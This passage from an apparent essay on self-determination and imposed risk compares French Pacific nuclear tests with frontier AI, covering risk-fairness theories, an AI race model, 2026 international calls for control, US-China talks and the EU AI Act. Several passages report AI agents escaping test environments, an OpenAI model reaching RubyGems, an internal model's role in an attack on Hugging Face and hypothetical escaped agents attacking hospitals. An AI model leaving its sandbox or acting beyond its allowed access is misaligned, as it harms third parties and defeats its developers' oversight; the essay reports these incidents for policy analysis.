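Outsiders therefore generally have a legal claim to care, notice and consultation, but not to a vote or a veto. This is less than the all-affected principle would give them and close to what Stilz would allow. Part of the American position still stands, because the United States may lawfully refuse to let a global body decide which models American companies train. But if it knows that one of those models is likely to do serious damage in Kenya, existing law is best read as requiring it to try to prevent the damage and warn the Kenyans, though they would struggle to find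 a court that could enforce this.

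## Nuclear tests in the Pacific and the self-determination of those exposed

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from exploding nuclear weapons above ground in the South Pacific. France justified the tests as a national decision about its own defense. The people exposed to the fallout, including those under French rule, could also appeal to self-determination.

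### Forty-one explosions

France built its own bomb because its leaders did not want to depend on American protection. "The defense of France must be French," President Charles de Gaulle told officers in Paris in 1959. He doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Few national choices are more serious than whether to build a bomb, and French voters knew about the program when they reelected him in 1965.

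France carried out its early nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara. After Algeria became independent in 1962, France moved its testing to Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, count 41 atmospheric tests there between 1966 and 1974, with a combined yield equivalent to 10.1 million tons of TNT, or roughly 670 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout reached the Gambier Islands, the atoll of Tureia and, in July 1974, Tahiti, where most French Polynesians lived.

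In 2006, France's atomic energy commission reconstructed the radiation doses from the tests and estimated that about 11,000 people had received more than one millisievert in a year. That is the French legal limit for the public and less than most people get from natural sources. Philippe and colleagues checked this work against measurements from the time of the tests, found in documents the government declassified in 2013, and modeled how the wind had carried the radioactive clouds. They concluded that the official maximum doses for key tests may be two to 10 times too low, and that about 110,000 people, or 90 percent of the population, may have exceeded the limit. Most of the increase comes from one test, Centaure, whose cloud crossed Tahiti.

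These figures are estimates, and a dose of one millisievert adds very little to a person's risk of cancer. But the official figures have had little outside checking. The experts who reviewed them for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2009 assumed that the French data and calculations were correct.

France did not pass a general compensation law until 2010. The law presumes that the tests caused any of 23 listed cancers in people who were in the affected areas at the time, but it originally let officials refuse a claim if they judged the risk "negligible". By 2017 they had paid 31 of 1,039 claims. The French parliament then removed that exception, but later let officials refuse anyone whose dose fell below one millisievert a year. A June 2020 law about the COVID-19 pandemic extended this threshold to older claims. Philippe and colleagues estimate that about 10 times as many people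 could qualify as the official figures suggest.

### The case in The Hague

In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia claimed the right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". New Zealand argued in the court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973) that only some benefit could justify extra radiation and that its people were getting none.

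France refused to appear, saying that its acceptance of the Court's authority excluded disputes about national defense. In letters to the two governments, it pointed out that their own radiation experts had found no danger to public health, and it dismissed fears about long-term effects as conjecture.

On June 22, 1973, the judges of the International Court of Justice voted eight to six for an interim order telling France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand. The evidence did not rule out irreparable damage, and the judges considered that enough for an order while the case continued. They had not found that the tests were harmful or illegal. France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests anyway, in the summers of 1973 and 1974.

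In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was over. In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said that these atmospheric tests would be the last. In December the International Court of Justice (1974) held that such public statements legally bound France, even though France had addressed them to nobody in particular and received nothing in return. The judges therefore decided, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", according to the Court's summary of the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974).

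Australia and New Zealand got an end to atmospheric testing, but the Court never ruled on whether they had a right to it. France continued testing under the atolls until 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

### The people under the testing state's rule

The interim order also covered the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, for which New Zealand took responsibility. It did not mention the people of French Polynesia, who lived much closer to the explosions. Only states can bring cases to the Court, and France represented the Polynesians. If France had obeyed the order, Tahiti would probably have escaped the Centaure cloud, but only as a side effect of protecting Australians.

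In a 1958 referendum, about 64 percent of voters in French Polynesia backed staying with France. A defender of France could say that the Polynesians had chosen to be French, but they voted before Paris had announced any tests in Polynesia. Soon after the vote, French authorities also arrested the leader of the campaign for independence, Pouvanaa a Oopa, and a French court annulled his conviction only in 2018. As citizens, Polynesians could vote in national elections, but they made up about a quarter of 1 percent of the French population, so they could not have outvoted the rest of France about the tests. Their position was rather like that of the Germans in Stilz's imagined annexation.

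The Marshall Islanders had even less say. The United States captured the islands from Japan in the Second World War, and from 1947 it governed them as a UN trust territory, with a duty to prepare the people for self-government and to protect their health and land. It carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. Before the first test, the navy moved the 167 people of Bikini off their atoll. Some returned in the 1970s but had to leave again in 1978 because of the radiation, and the community still lives elsewhere.

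The largest test, Castle Bravo in March 1954, exploded with a force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Fallout covered the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate it. The Marshallese petitioned the UN that spring to end the tests or at least make them safer. The Trusteeship Council, which oversaw trust territories like the Marshall Islands, only recommended precautions, and the tests continued for four more years. A 1986 settlement provided $150 million and ended the islanders' claims in American courts. A tribunal set up under the settlement awarded more than $2 billion, but the money ran out and most of it remains unpaid.

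The tests exposed both independent neighbors, which had governments to speak for them, and peoples ruled by the country conducting the tests. A country in the first group can also contain people in the second. In the 1950s, Australia let Britain test nuclear weapons at Maralinga, on Aboriginal land, without asking the Aboriginal people who lived there.

### The same value on both sides

If France's choice deserved respect because a people should be able to shape its own life, the same reason applies to Polynesians and Marshallese. A choice that may destroy another people's life together, or put that life under foreign control, threatens the self-determination that made the choice worth respecting. France could not then justify its choice simply by appealing to its own self-determination, because that appeal would count at least as much for the people it endangered.

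This symmetry argument covers only choices that could end or dominate a people's common life, and it does not give outsiders a vote. It clearly applies to the Bikinians, who lost the place where they had lived together. It probably does not apply to Australians, because the fallout there was light and they continued to govern themselves. Australians could still object to the risk to their health, but on other grounds, such as the no-harm rule.

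Stilz's account already forbids a people from doing significant harm to others. The symmetry argument supports a similar limit without a theory of global justice, so it should have some force even with a nationalist who rejects such theories. The nationalist could reply that self-determination only protects against coercion, and that France coerced nobody in Sydney. This is a better reply than claiming that only France's self-determination matters, which would give foreigners no reason to respect it.

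The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) argues in *Self-determination as non-domination* that, contrary to the common view, a people needs more than freedom from interference inside its borders to govern itself. A powerful neighbor can leave a people alone and still control the conditions under which it has to act. Her example is the United States, which rarely interferes directly in Mexico's government but greatly limits what that government can do.

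In her view, a people is self-determining when others do not dominate it. Outsiders should normally stay out of its affairs, but if they believe its actions harm them, they can claim a right to negotiate. The peoples involved should then set up a common body where they have equal status, and those too poor or weak to take part properly should get help. On this account, France had a duty to negotiate with the Polynesians as well as the Australians, and Australia had earlier had a duty to negotiate with the people of Maralinga.

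Young wrote about peoples who live side by side, especially indigenous peoples and Israelis and Palestinians, so applying her account across an ocean extends it. Based on her reasoning, I expect the extension to hold wherever one people's actions greatly affect another that has much less power.

*Politics of Difference and Nationalism*, a reply to Young, argues that weaker democratic nations need a right to non-interference before her arrangement can work. The paper has a point, because a people will not negotiate as an equal if a stronger one can overrule it at home. Young's account works better alongside the protection of borders than as a replacement for it.

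### From fallout to AI

AI could cause a catastrophe that ends a people's self-government, such as a pandemic that wrecks a small country's institutions. The symmetry argument implies that the country responsible could not excuse the risk by appealing to its own self-determination.

The other route is domination, which need not kill anyone. A mild form may already exist. *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* (Barrett, 2026) compares data to the cash crops that foreign lenders once pressed African countries to grow. Barrett argues that outside technology powers still set the terms of African AI development, and she wants Africans to own and control their own systems. A Kenyan government that depends on foreign suppliers is limited in what it can do, but it can still pass laws, change suppliers and build some things itself.

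It might lose those options if one state gained what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every important area indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI would give the United States such an advantage, but they worry that rivals might believe it would and start a war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, by which they mean using AI to threaten their survival as countries.

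### Can a dominant state promise restraint?

The United States could make a promise, and under the 1974 ruling a president's public promise could be legally binding if he intended it to be. But Giscard's promise was fairly easy to keep, because France could continue its program underground. An American promise would matter most when the United States was tempted to break it and could do so safely.

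Patell and Guest describe two reasons for doubt. A penalty that deters the United States today might do little to deter a country with overwhelming power. American intentions could also change if a new president takes office or if power changes the people who hold it. Spending a lot of money now to show good faith would not help much, since an aggressive government would gladly spend as much if doing so gave it time to get ahead.

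They find more promise in measures that would change the United States' later incentives or capabilities. It could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. It could also build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities or refused to use them against other countries. A modest step would be to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their systems should behave.

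Each of these measures has serious problems. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that no secret data center held a different model. A system without obviously dangerous abilities might still help invent a weapon. Patell and Guest conclude that fully reassuring rivals would be very hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. If rivals were unsure, several partial measures together might be enough to prevent a war.

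Preventing a war is a much lower standard than Young's. A country that survives only because Washington chooses to spare it is still under Washington's power, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Measures that make trampling impossible come closer to her standard than those that make it unlikely. The strategy also gives the United States much more reason to reassure China, which could start a dangerous war, than Kenya, which could not. Kenyans would benefit from a general rule about sovereignty in American models, but they would need another way to get a place in the negotiations.

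### Would every people get a veto?

In its broadest claim, Australia objected to any fallout that arrived without its consent, which came close to a veto. Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who voted against the interim order, asked whether France could lose its rights through "the mere expression of the will of Australia", according to Bishop's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)* (1973). He thought a state was free to act within its sovereignty and owed reparation only once the damage was clearly established.

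His objection is convincing against a right to block every risk, because almost any large project would have an opponent among the 193 UN members. It is much less convincing against the symmetry argument, which covers only threats to a people's survival or self-government. Reparation afterward also cannot help a people that no longer exists. Young asks for negotiation rather than a veto, but she does not say how her common body would decide when negotiations fail. Requiring everyone's agreement would bring back the veto, so the body would need another rule, such as a large majority or a decision by an independent panel.

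### Does it matter that fallout was measurable?

Instruments could detect French fallout in Australia, whereas nobody has measured the chance that AI will destroy or dominate a people. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the harm from fallout was also uncertain. In May 1973 Australian and French scientists agreed on how much fallout had landed but not on the biological risk, according to the *Joint Dissenting Opinion* of Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, four of the judges who thought Australia deserved a full hearing. In Polynesia even the doses were still disputed almost 50 years later, partly because France had kept the records secret.

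Still, everyone in 1973 knew that the bombs released radioactive material and that large doses of it caused cancer. Researchers have no comparable agreement about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and Patell and Guest call the abilities behind a decisive advantage speculative. This objection therefore weakens a demand to stop all frontier development, but it gives exposed peoples a stronger reason to demand independent tests and access to the results. The Polynesian records show what can happen when the party creating the risk also controls the evidence.

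### Stopping limits a people too

France wanted the bomb so that it would not have to rely on another country for its survival. A rule against having one would have seriously restricted its self-determination. A permanent ban on advanced AI could likewise deprive a people of new medicines, wealth and a means of defense. Anyone who makes the symmetry argument has to count these losses, because the argument rests on the value of a people shaping its own future.

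This is probably the strongest of the objections, but its force depends on what outsiders ask for. Australia asked France to stop testing in the atmosphere, and France kept its nuclear weapons after it stopped. Similarly, a country could still develop AI if it had to isolate dangerous training runs or delay a release until outsiders had checked it. A permanent ban would need much better evidence of danger. Even a temporary halt could leave a country under somebody else's power if a rival kept going.

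## The risks the United States and China impose on each other and on everyone else

French nuclear tests in the South Pacific exposed Australians to fallout, while Australia posed no comparable risk to the French. Frontier AI is different because American and Chinese companies each endanger people in the other's country, as well as people everywhere else. If the US government complains about a dangerous Chinese model, China can point to the American ones. It can't respond that way to Kenya, which builds no frontier models.

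### Two tests for imposed risk

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), by the American legal scholar George Fletcher, gives one explanation of why this difference matters. Fletcher argued that harmful conduct should be judged by whether it was fair to the victim, rather than by whether it was worthwhile for society as a whole. On his account, a person may claim compensation for an injury if the risk that caused it was "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks she imposed in return. A pilot who crashes into a house owes the family compensation even if he flew carefully, because people in houses do not endanger pilots. Two pilots who collide in midair have exposed each other to much the same danger, so neither has a claim unless the other was careless.

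Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident. Applying his principle to complaints made before an accident extends it, but a global catastrophe might leave no court to award damages afterward.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also considers whether the exposed person benefits. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a presumption that nobody may put another person at risk. Applied strictly, this would forbid driving, so he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic might pass this test even for a woman who never drives, because she still benefits from ambulances and deliveries. Under Fletcher's principle, taken literally, she would have grounds for complaint because she hardly endangers the drivers.

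### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. States A and B develop frontier AI. Every year, each creates a 0.5 percent chance of global catastrophe and gains 10 units of benefit. State C creates no such risk and gains 1 unit.

If the two dangers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent a year, or about 9.5 percent over ten years. A and B face the full 1 percent too, since each is exposed to its own program as well as the other's. The last two columns show each state's gain minus its expected yearly loss, for two guesses at how much it would lose in a catastrophe.

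| State | Yearly risk from others | Yearly risk it imposes on others | Yearly gain | Net gain if a catastrophe costs 500 | Net gain if it costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | about −5 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | about −5 |
| C | about 1% | 0 | 1 | about −4 | about −14 |

Under Fletcher's test, A and B have no complaint against each other because they impose equal risks on each other. C has a complaint against both, even though it gains.

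The result of Hansson's test depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it meant a loss of 500 units, A and B would have a net gain, and only C could say that the practice works against it. At 1,500 units all three would have a net loss, so A and B could complain as well, even though they endanger each other equally. At 50 units C would have a net gain of half a unit, but it could still object that it faces the same danger as the others for a tenth of the benefit.

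Under Fletcher's test, C could remove the imbalance by starting an equally dangerous program of its own. Nobody would then have a complaint, even though the yearly chance of catastrophe would have risen to about 1.5 percent. China's claim to an equal right to develop AI has the same weakness. Hansson's test is therefore better for catastrophes, but it is harder to apply because it requires estimating what everyone gains and how much harm a catastrophe would do.

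### Have racing states given up their complaints?

A country can join a race without accepting its dangers, though a defender of the American or Chinese program could argue otherwise. In the example, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,500 units. If A stopped alone, it would give up its 10 units and still face an expected loss of about 7.5 units a year from B's program. If it raced, its expected net loss would be only about 5. Both countries would be better off if both stopped, but neither gains by stopping first, so A may race even if it thinks the danger is far too high.

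*Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by AI company employees, says that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. A country's decision to match its rival under that pressure is poor evidence of consent.

Fletcher's article discusses a case in which an armed robber got into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver jumped out while the taxi was moving, and it ran onto the sidewalk and injured a mother and her two small children. In 1941 a court held that the driver had not been negligent. Fletcher treated this kind of compulsion as an excuse, which means the driver escapes blame for a risk that the family had not accepted and should never have had to bear.

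Governments racing to develop AI have a weaker excuse than the driver, because he had only seconds to act, while they have had years and can talk to each other. A government that turned down a pause it could verify could no longer claim that its rival had forced it to race. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reason sounds more like wanting to win than being forced to race.

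Even if a government did waive its complaint, its citizens would keep theirs. If two drunk men race their cars along a narrow road, each with a family in the back seat, the drivers have little ground to complain about each other, but the families can complain about both of them, and so can anyone on the sidewalk. American and Chinese citizens are in the families' position. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who set the pace.

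Equal risk doesn't make the race worth running for the drivers either. It means that neither is exploiting the other, but both may die.

### When self-interest favors a pause

The usual objection to a moratorium is that no state would have an interest in stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe hurts both states, and the harm can exceed the value of a safe win.

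A state that pauses has a safety level, *s*, of 1, so if it wins there is no catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning through a boost *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

The paper derives two thresholds. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

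cost of catastrophe ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

and it prefers to pause even though its rival is racing when

cost of catastrophe ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

For two equally capable states, *q* is 0.5. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, which the paper calls "Preemption". If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). Between these thresholds, each will pause if it believes that the other will ("Trust"). When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up ("Subversion").

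Pausing gets easier when there is less to win or when it is less certain how to win it. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure by judgment rather than calculation, though it is reasonable enough. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, that between 38 and 51 percent of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and that an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. With 5 percent, the thresholds for equal states become about 2.9 and 5.2. A smaller danger weakens the case for pausing together, but a state that pauses alone also loses less, because in the model a state that cuts fewer corners gains less speed.

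More importantly, the model assumes that two states that pause still have even chances of winning, and that the winner gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. That is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. A real moratorium might last for decades or end with the safety problem unsolved, so the model probably overstates how attractive pausing would be.

The authors acknowledge other simplifications, including a single round of play and only two players. They expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. The model also omits sabotage between rivals. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

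The claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is the least convincing part of the argument. Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would support the claim better, but the US government's public response has been mixed.

The model shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it includes only the two states' own gains and losses. It leaves out Kenya's losses, so a risk that both states consider worth taking could still be terrible for everyone else.

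### What other countries said in 2026

On September 21, 2026, 22 leaders and ministers published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway's prime minister and Finland's president initiated it, and the first signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India were also not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

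The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that nine more countries soon joined. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), summarizing a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, says more than 30 political leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency. The call itself is a little more cautious, asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability levels.

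The signatories complain mainly that they face risks they don't control. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that effective safeguards required international cooperation because the risks crossed borders, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing capacity to essential supplies and warned that a country without them "risks having its choices narrowed by somebody else".

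Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in November. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a few companies had the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres called on governments to start discussing a common framework for managing the risks.

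The complaint about benefits is less specific. The September call was for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that AI's promise is best realized when humanity shares the benefits. Daily Sabah (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

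*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) gives a reason to think the gap could widen. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labor, including telemarketing and IT services, to companies in richer ones. If AI can do that work for less, the companies may bring it home and automate it. A country in C's position could then lose more from AI than it gains.

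Late notice also became a complaint. Albanese signed the call, which includes a request for shared reporting of serious incidents, two days before he told Australians about the Medicare breach. On October 28, Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting for leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. At the meeting, Wong proposed that countries share reports of failures and near misses, as airlines do, starting with a pilot program.

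These governments asked for testing, verification and warnings, not for a vote on what American or Chinese companies train. Those requests are fairly close to the oversight that Stilz would accept. The governments also had more opportunity to speak than many of the people they represent. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes the Security Council's September meeting because, apart from member states' delegates, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke there.

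### Benefits, suppliers and would-be developers

Washington or Beijing could reply that these countries already gain from other people's AI. A medicine that an American company discovers with AI can cure Kenyans, and a Kenyan programmer can use a Chinese open model for free. These benefits change nothing under Fletcher's test, but they matter under Hansson's, because the figure of 1 unit for C's gain might be too low. If a catastrophe would cost 500 units, C would come out ahead once its gain passed about 5. The arrangement might still be unfair, and C would come out ahead only if the benefits arrived. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, which suggests that much of the gain hasn't arrived yet.

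Some of the complaining countries also help build frontier AI. The Netherlands signed the call, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government profits from the race and has some power to slow it, so its complaint is weaker than C's. Kenya contributes mostly low-paid data labeling, which gives it hardly any influence over what the companies do.

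Buyers share some responsibility too, because their money pays for the next model. They can use that money as leverage. LaForge and Orr want these countries to make access to their combined markets conditional on meeting safety requirements. A small country that refused to buy on its own would lose the benefits and still face the danger.

An awkward reply to the complainants is that several of them want to develop frontier AI themselves. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a European Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG, a European research organization, described as the best-funded nonprofit AI project in the world. If Germany trains models as dangerous as American ones, under Fletcher's principle it will lose its complaint against the United States, but Kenya will still have one against Germany. Until then, Germany's wish to build such models imposes no risk on anyone, and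 its complaint is consistent as long as it would accept the testing it asks of others.

Many countries have more modest aims for AI than the United States and China. Valtonen said that Europe's need for secure computing power had "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI", and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers need enough capacity to avoid depending on American or Chinese decisions, without trying to match either country. A hospital in Nairobi that runs an existing model on its own computers poses no serious risk to people in other countries.

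### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on September 20, 2026, while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met on September 24, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported. They agreed on a dialogue about AI and a system for alerting each other to serious incidents.

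Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10, eight days before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

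Even a modest arrangement between the United States and China could help the rest of the world. It could help prevent a war in which Beijing mistook an escaped American AI agent for an attack, which would hurt many other countries too. Sharing ways to test models could also make both countries' releases safer. In the worked example, a deal that cut A's and B's risks from 0.5 to 0.1 percent each would reduce C's exposure from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If C would lose 500 units in a catastrophe, it would then roughly break even.

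But A and B have no strong reason to make that deal. If the cost is 500 units, each gains 5 units by racing, so they could sincerely agree to manage their rivalry while keeping both programs running, which would leave C worse off. They might also agree to stop anyone else from catching up. Their agreement would settle their complaints against each other, but not C's, which C never authorized them to settle.

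Two agreements from the summer of 1963 show the difference. In June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It made accidental nuclear war less likely, which was good for everyone, but it connected only Washington and Moscow. In August, the same two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere and was open to every other state. People living downwind were exposed to much less fallout, whether or not their governments had helped negotiate the treaty. France and China did not sign and went on to test in the atmosphere, so the treaty did not protect Polynesians from fallout from French tests.

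Like the hotline, the AI channel so far seems to link only the two governments. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking hospitals in several countries, the Chinese government might hear about it within hours, while Kenya's government would hear only if somebody decided to call. The United States and China could partly fix this with little effort by passing basic alerts to Wong's pilot program, if it goes ahead.

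## The EU AI Act as an outsider's say over American developers

Other governments ask for testing and warnings, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires them by law from American companies that sell advanced AI in Europe. The Act is extraterritorial regulation, meaning that its rules apply to conduct or companies outside the EU. It covers some of what American companies do in California and Texas, though Americans had no vote on it.

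### Whom the Act covers

Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing something on the market means making it available there for the first time, even for free. The Act also covers a foreign company's AI system if people use the system's output in the Union. A Dallas company that runs software to rank job applicants for a Berlin employer can't avoid the Act by keeping its computers in Texas. But the clause about output mentions only systems (finished applications), so the duties on general-purpose models depend mainly on whether a company has placed the model on the EU market.

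Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers.

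The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that number. A provider of such a model has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as the law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

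### The model that never leaves the laboratory

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. A separate exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research. These exemptions are sensible for a university, or for a company trying out a product it may abandon. They work less well for frontier AI, because a company can get a great deal of use from a model it never sells.

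Suppose a company in California trains a model that is extremely good at hacking, and lets only its own engineers use it, to write code and help design the next model. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models are generally outside the Act. If he is right, the company has no obligations under the Act for this model, even though its agents might attack a French hospital or someone might steal the model.

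Some lawyers argue that the Act may cover even models that companies never release. Andrš (2026) makes this case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, and notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal use under the Act, and tests them against the research exemptions. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives this view some support, though a recital can't override the articles it explains. It excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Paris might well be essential to it.

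According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That seems to contradict the exemption for development. The most likely explanation is that selling a model in Europe brings its earlier training under the Act. If so, a model that nobody sells there stays outside the Act.

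In October a Commission official said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This reading would cover the attack on the French hospital, but only after it happened. It could also be challenged, because an agent that breaks into a server is not a product offered for sale. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that lawyers had reached no clear consensus. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a model built only for the Pentagon would be exempt.

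### Penalties and enforcement

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is therefore €600 million. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with €100 million could be fined 15 percent of its turnover.

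If the big company made a quarter of its sales in the EU, losing that market would cost it €5 billion a year in sales, much more than the largest fine. The Commission's powers to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it are therefore a stronger threat than the fines.

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. Later that month, the office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s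 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Mondaq dates these letters August 29 and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them August 24 and says they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under the separate procedure for AI systems. But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and the Act allows fines for refusing, so Mondaq is probably right that the letters were binding.

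The Commission's language got tougher in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Soares found that Brussels had acknowledged that a report from OpenAI was missing. The report concerned an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

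On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had apparently not formally opened an investigation, despite October headlines about one, since Virkkunen said in November that investigations were also possible.

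So far the EU has mostly written letters, but it can demand answers from companies and fine them for giving false ones. This puts it in a better position than Australia, which learned of the Medicare intrusion from an email that OpenAI chose to send.

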